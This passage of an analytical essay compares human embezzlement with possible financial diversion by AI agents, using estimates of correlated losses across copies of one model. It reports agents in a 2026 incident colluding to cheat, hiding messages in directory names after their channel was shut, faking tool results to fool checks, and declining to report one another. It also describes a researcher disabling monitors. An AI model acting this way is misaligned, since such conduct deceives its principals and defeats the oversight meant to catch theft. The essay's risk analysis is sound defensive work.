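Few embezzlers would risk prison to improve a stranger's chances, but at Hugging Face some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. The agents divided up the work, and "recruiters" sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

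But the coordination was often clumsy. Agents clashed over shared infrastructure, and some crashed their own machines. They also left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to find, whereas human conspirators can talk in person without leaving a written record.

A principal can try to cut the agents' means of communication. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents had been leaving each other notes in a software repository since May. OpenAI took the compromised repository offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on 8 July agents began hiding messages in the names of its directories. The formula for loss at discovery assumes that a scheme ends when the principal finds it, but here some communication between agents continued after the repair.

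### Complete logs that may go unread

Human thieves usually try to conceal their thefts. Only 11 per cent of the ACFE's cases involved no concealment, and the most common method was creating false paper documents. A company that runs an AI agent can record every action the agent takes, which should greatly shorten the detection lag if somebody reads the record.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's premises to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they considered it "completely infeasible" to do this by hand. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

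The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, more than three times what the median dishonest manager takes. A company would be unlikely to spend that much looking for an ordinary theft. Routine monitoring is much cheaper because it can be limited to a few warning signs instead of reconstructing everything that happened.

Agents may also alter the record. At Hugging Face, they believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not built such a check. This belief led them to look for ways to falsify the transcripts rather than stop cheating. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool results, although all those that the investigators noticed were small tests.

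METR's evidence on monitoring is more encouraging. Real monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read his or her notes, as they can often read a model's reasoning.

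None of this measures how long a slow theft would last. Chu reviewed 116 papers on the security of AI agents, published up to April 2026, and found that none of the benchmarks surveyed tests threats that build up over many separate sessions. A purchasing agent that overpaid one supplier by a little each week would be such a threat. The logs should help people detect an agent's theft sooner than a human's, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

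### No colleagues who notice a lifestyle

The most common warning sign among human perpetrators is living beyond their means, which an AI agent will not show. Nor will a colleague overhear it making a suspicious telephone call. Employees supply just over half of the tips that expose fraud, so losing them as observers should lengthen the lag before detection.

Suppliers and customers can still provide tips when the agent is an AI. The ACFE attributes 34 per cent of tips to people outside the organisation, and a supplier who keeps losing contracts to a worse rival will complain whether the buyer is a person or a machine. Victims outside the company can also raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did.

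Other AI systems might take over the reporting role of human colleagues. The first evidence is discouraging. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 or so agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. But these agents shared an interest in cheating, and reporting it was not their job. An AI monitor that was told to look for theft and had no stake in the task might do much better.

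How much an AI monitor helps depends partly on whether it resembles the agent it watches. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 per cent of thefts. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of thefts will get past both, but if they always make the same mistakes, 20 per cent will, and the second monitor adds nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by twelve models. A majority vote among five of them achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independent mistakes would have allowed. The paper also cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A company should therefore not assume that each extra AI monitor adds as much protection as an independent one would.

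### No career history, but extensive testing

A newly released model has no work history to check, but this matters little because most human perpetrators also had clean records. Before giving the model any money, a principal can test it in thousands of invented scenarios that tempt it to divert funds, which no job applicant would tolerate.

An agent that would divert in 1 out of 100 situations of some kind has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent tests of that kind without diverting. After 3,000 tests with no diversion, the principal could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 0.1 per cent. It helps that copies of an agent share a disposition, because the principal can learn about all of them by testing one, whereas interviewing one manager tells the principal nothing about the next.

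Testing could therefore lower the propensity of the agents that a company uses. This holds only if the tests resemble the job and the model behaves in them as it would at work. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and METR gave little weight to benchmarks of this kind in its own assessment. A new version of the model also needs new tests, because changing the model is like replacing the entire staff at once.

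### An illustrative estimate

A hypothetical example shows how these differences combine. A company gives 1,000 AI agents the authority of human managers. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance of diverting money at some time during its deployment. Each one that does takes the same amount as the median dishonest manager in the ACFE's survey, $125,000 over 14 months.

If the agents act independently, about 10 divert, and the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $125,000, or $1.25 million. The total is fairly predictable: there is about a 97 per cent chance that between 4 and 17 agents divert, for a loss of between $0.5 million and $2.1 million.

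If all 1,000 agents share one disposition, either none divert or all do. The expected loss is still $1.25 million, but it now comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing $125 million. A company could pay for ten ordinary frauds out of its yearly budget, but a $125 million loss might ruin it.

Even a modest correlation makes a great difference. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ, the total varies as much, relative to its size, as it would with this many independent agents:

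effective number = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, the effective number is about 10, so averaging protects the company with its 1,000 agents about as much as it would with ten independent ones.

Correlation also makes a clean record less informative. If 1,000 independent agents each had a 1 per cent chance of diverting, the chance that none would do so is about 0.004 per cent, so a deployment without theft would be strong evidence that the true propensity is lower. If the agents share one disposition, the chance of a clean deployment is 99 per cent, and the company learns almost nothing from it.

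The next step is to change the lag and the loss rate. The median manager takes about $8,900 a month, so if good monitoring cuts the lag to one month, each diverting agent takes only $8,900. If the agents also work ten times as fast as a person, each takes $89,000 in that month:

| Assumption | Loss per diverting agent | Expected loss | Loss if all 1,000 divert (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median manager's loss, 14 months | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $125 million |
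| Lag of one month at $8,900 a month | $8,900 | $89,000 | $8.9 million |
| Lag of one month, ten times the rate | $89,000 | $890,000 | $89 million |
| Mean manager's loss instead of median | $1,183,000 | $11.83 million | $1.183 billion |

The faster rate cancels most of the benefit of quicker detection. If the agents worked 1,000 times as fast as a person, the company would have to catch each one within about ten hours to keep its loss to $125,000.

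The last row uses the original lag and rate but replaces the median with the mean, which makes every total about 9.5 times as large. The mean is the correct figure for an expected total because a few very large cases account for much of the money. A quarter of managers' frauds cost $30,000 or less, and a quarter cost $564,000 or more. If identical agents in identical posts all took the same amount, the total could easily be anywhere from $30 million to $564 million. Even the mean of $1,183,000 is probably too low for human managers, because the ACFE caps the largest losses.

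The $125 million figure, on the other hand, may be too high, because it assumes that all 1,000 schemes run for 14 months. Discovering one should make the company suspect the rest. Suppose each scheme has the same constant chance of discovery as a typical manager's, discoveries are independent, and the company switches off every copy as soon as it catches one. The first discovery then comes after about 15 hours on average, a thousandth of the time it would take with one scheme. Since there are 1,000 times as many schemes but each runs for a thousandth as long, together they take about $180,000 on average, the same as a single scheme would.

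That result assumes that each theft has an independent chance of being discovered. If every copy hides its thefts in the same way, a monitor that misses one may miss them all, which would return the loss to $125 million. The danger from shared dispositions therefore depends as much on whether the checks fail together as on whether the agents do. The result also requires the company to recognise the first theft it discovers as a sign of a common fault and to be able to stop every copy.

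The estimate also does not account for exposure, meaning how much money the agents can reach. If the agents all draw on one account that holds $40 million, they cannot take $125 million. The principal can work out this limit from its own books without knowing anything about the agents' motives.

Most of the other inputs are not based on evidence about AI. The 1 per cent propensity is a guess. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but this count does not give a rate, and most of the incidents were probably not diversion. The monthly rate, the median loss and the mean all come from data on people. A few recent AI incidents provide lags, but none involves the slow theft of money. The evidence on correlation consists of measurements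 of shared mistakes and one large attack in which the agents were in contact. The tenfold increase in speed is an assumption, although a cautious one for a program that can act within seconds.

### Two readings of the human record

The human record can seem reassuring. People with access to other people's money have always stolen some of it, yet companies still make profits and towns still repair their roads. Even Dixon survived Rita Crundwell's embezzlement. If Hanson is right about proportional losses, a principal who delegates more to AI agents should still gain overall. Many controls also work the same way on AI agents as on people, including spending limits, second approvals and checks that goods have arrived.

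On the opposite reading, the record is misleading because those controls were never the only thing limiting losses. Most employees don't steal, and most of those who do take less than they could. If every manager in the purchasing manager's position took the full $200,000 of her exposure, the company would lose 167 times the expected $1,200 per manager under the same controls. A company that looked only at its past losses would credit its controls with preventing losses that its managers' restraint had prevented.

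The die-roll experiments and the Javanese road projects support this second reading, because people in both took much less than they could have. The Ugandan grants show how much can go missing without that restraint. People's independence from one another also helped, because an employer can survive ten dishonest managers if the other 990 keep the business running and some of them report what they see.

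This reading removes a reason to be confident that AI agents will be restrained, but it does not establish how likely they are to steal, or that they will steal more than people. An agent with no wants of its own, or with very good training, could be more restrained than any manager. The human figures cannot settle the question because they measure the restraint of people.

The reassuring reading is strongest where a control limits the loss however the agent behaves. If an agent can spend at most $50,000 a month and someone reliably checks each month's spending before allowing more, it can take no more than $50,000, whether its propensity to steal is 1 per cent or 100 per cent. But with 1,000 copies, the same rule permits a loss of $50 million in a month. Companies seldom need a ceiling on what all their managers might steal at once, because all of them are very unlikely to try. Copies of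 one model might all try, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

Institutions have also had a long time to get used to human thieves, whose habits change slowly, but AI agents change much faster. In its assessment in early 2026, METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months, and the Hugging Face attack followed in July.
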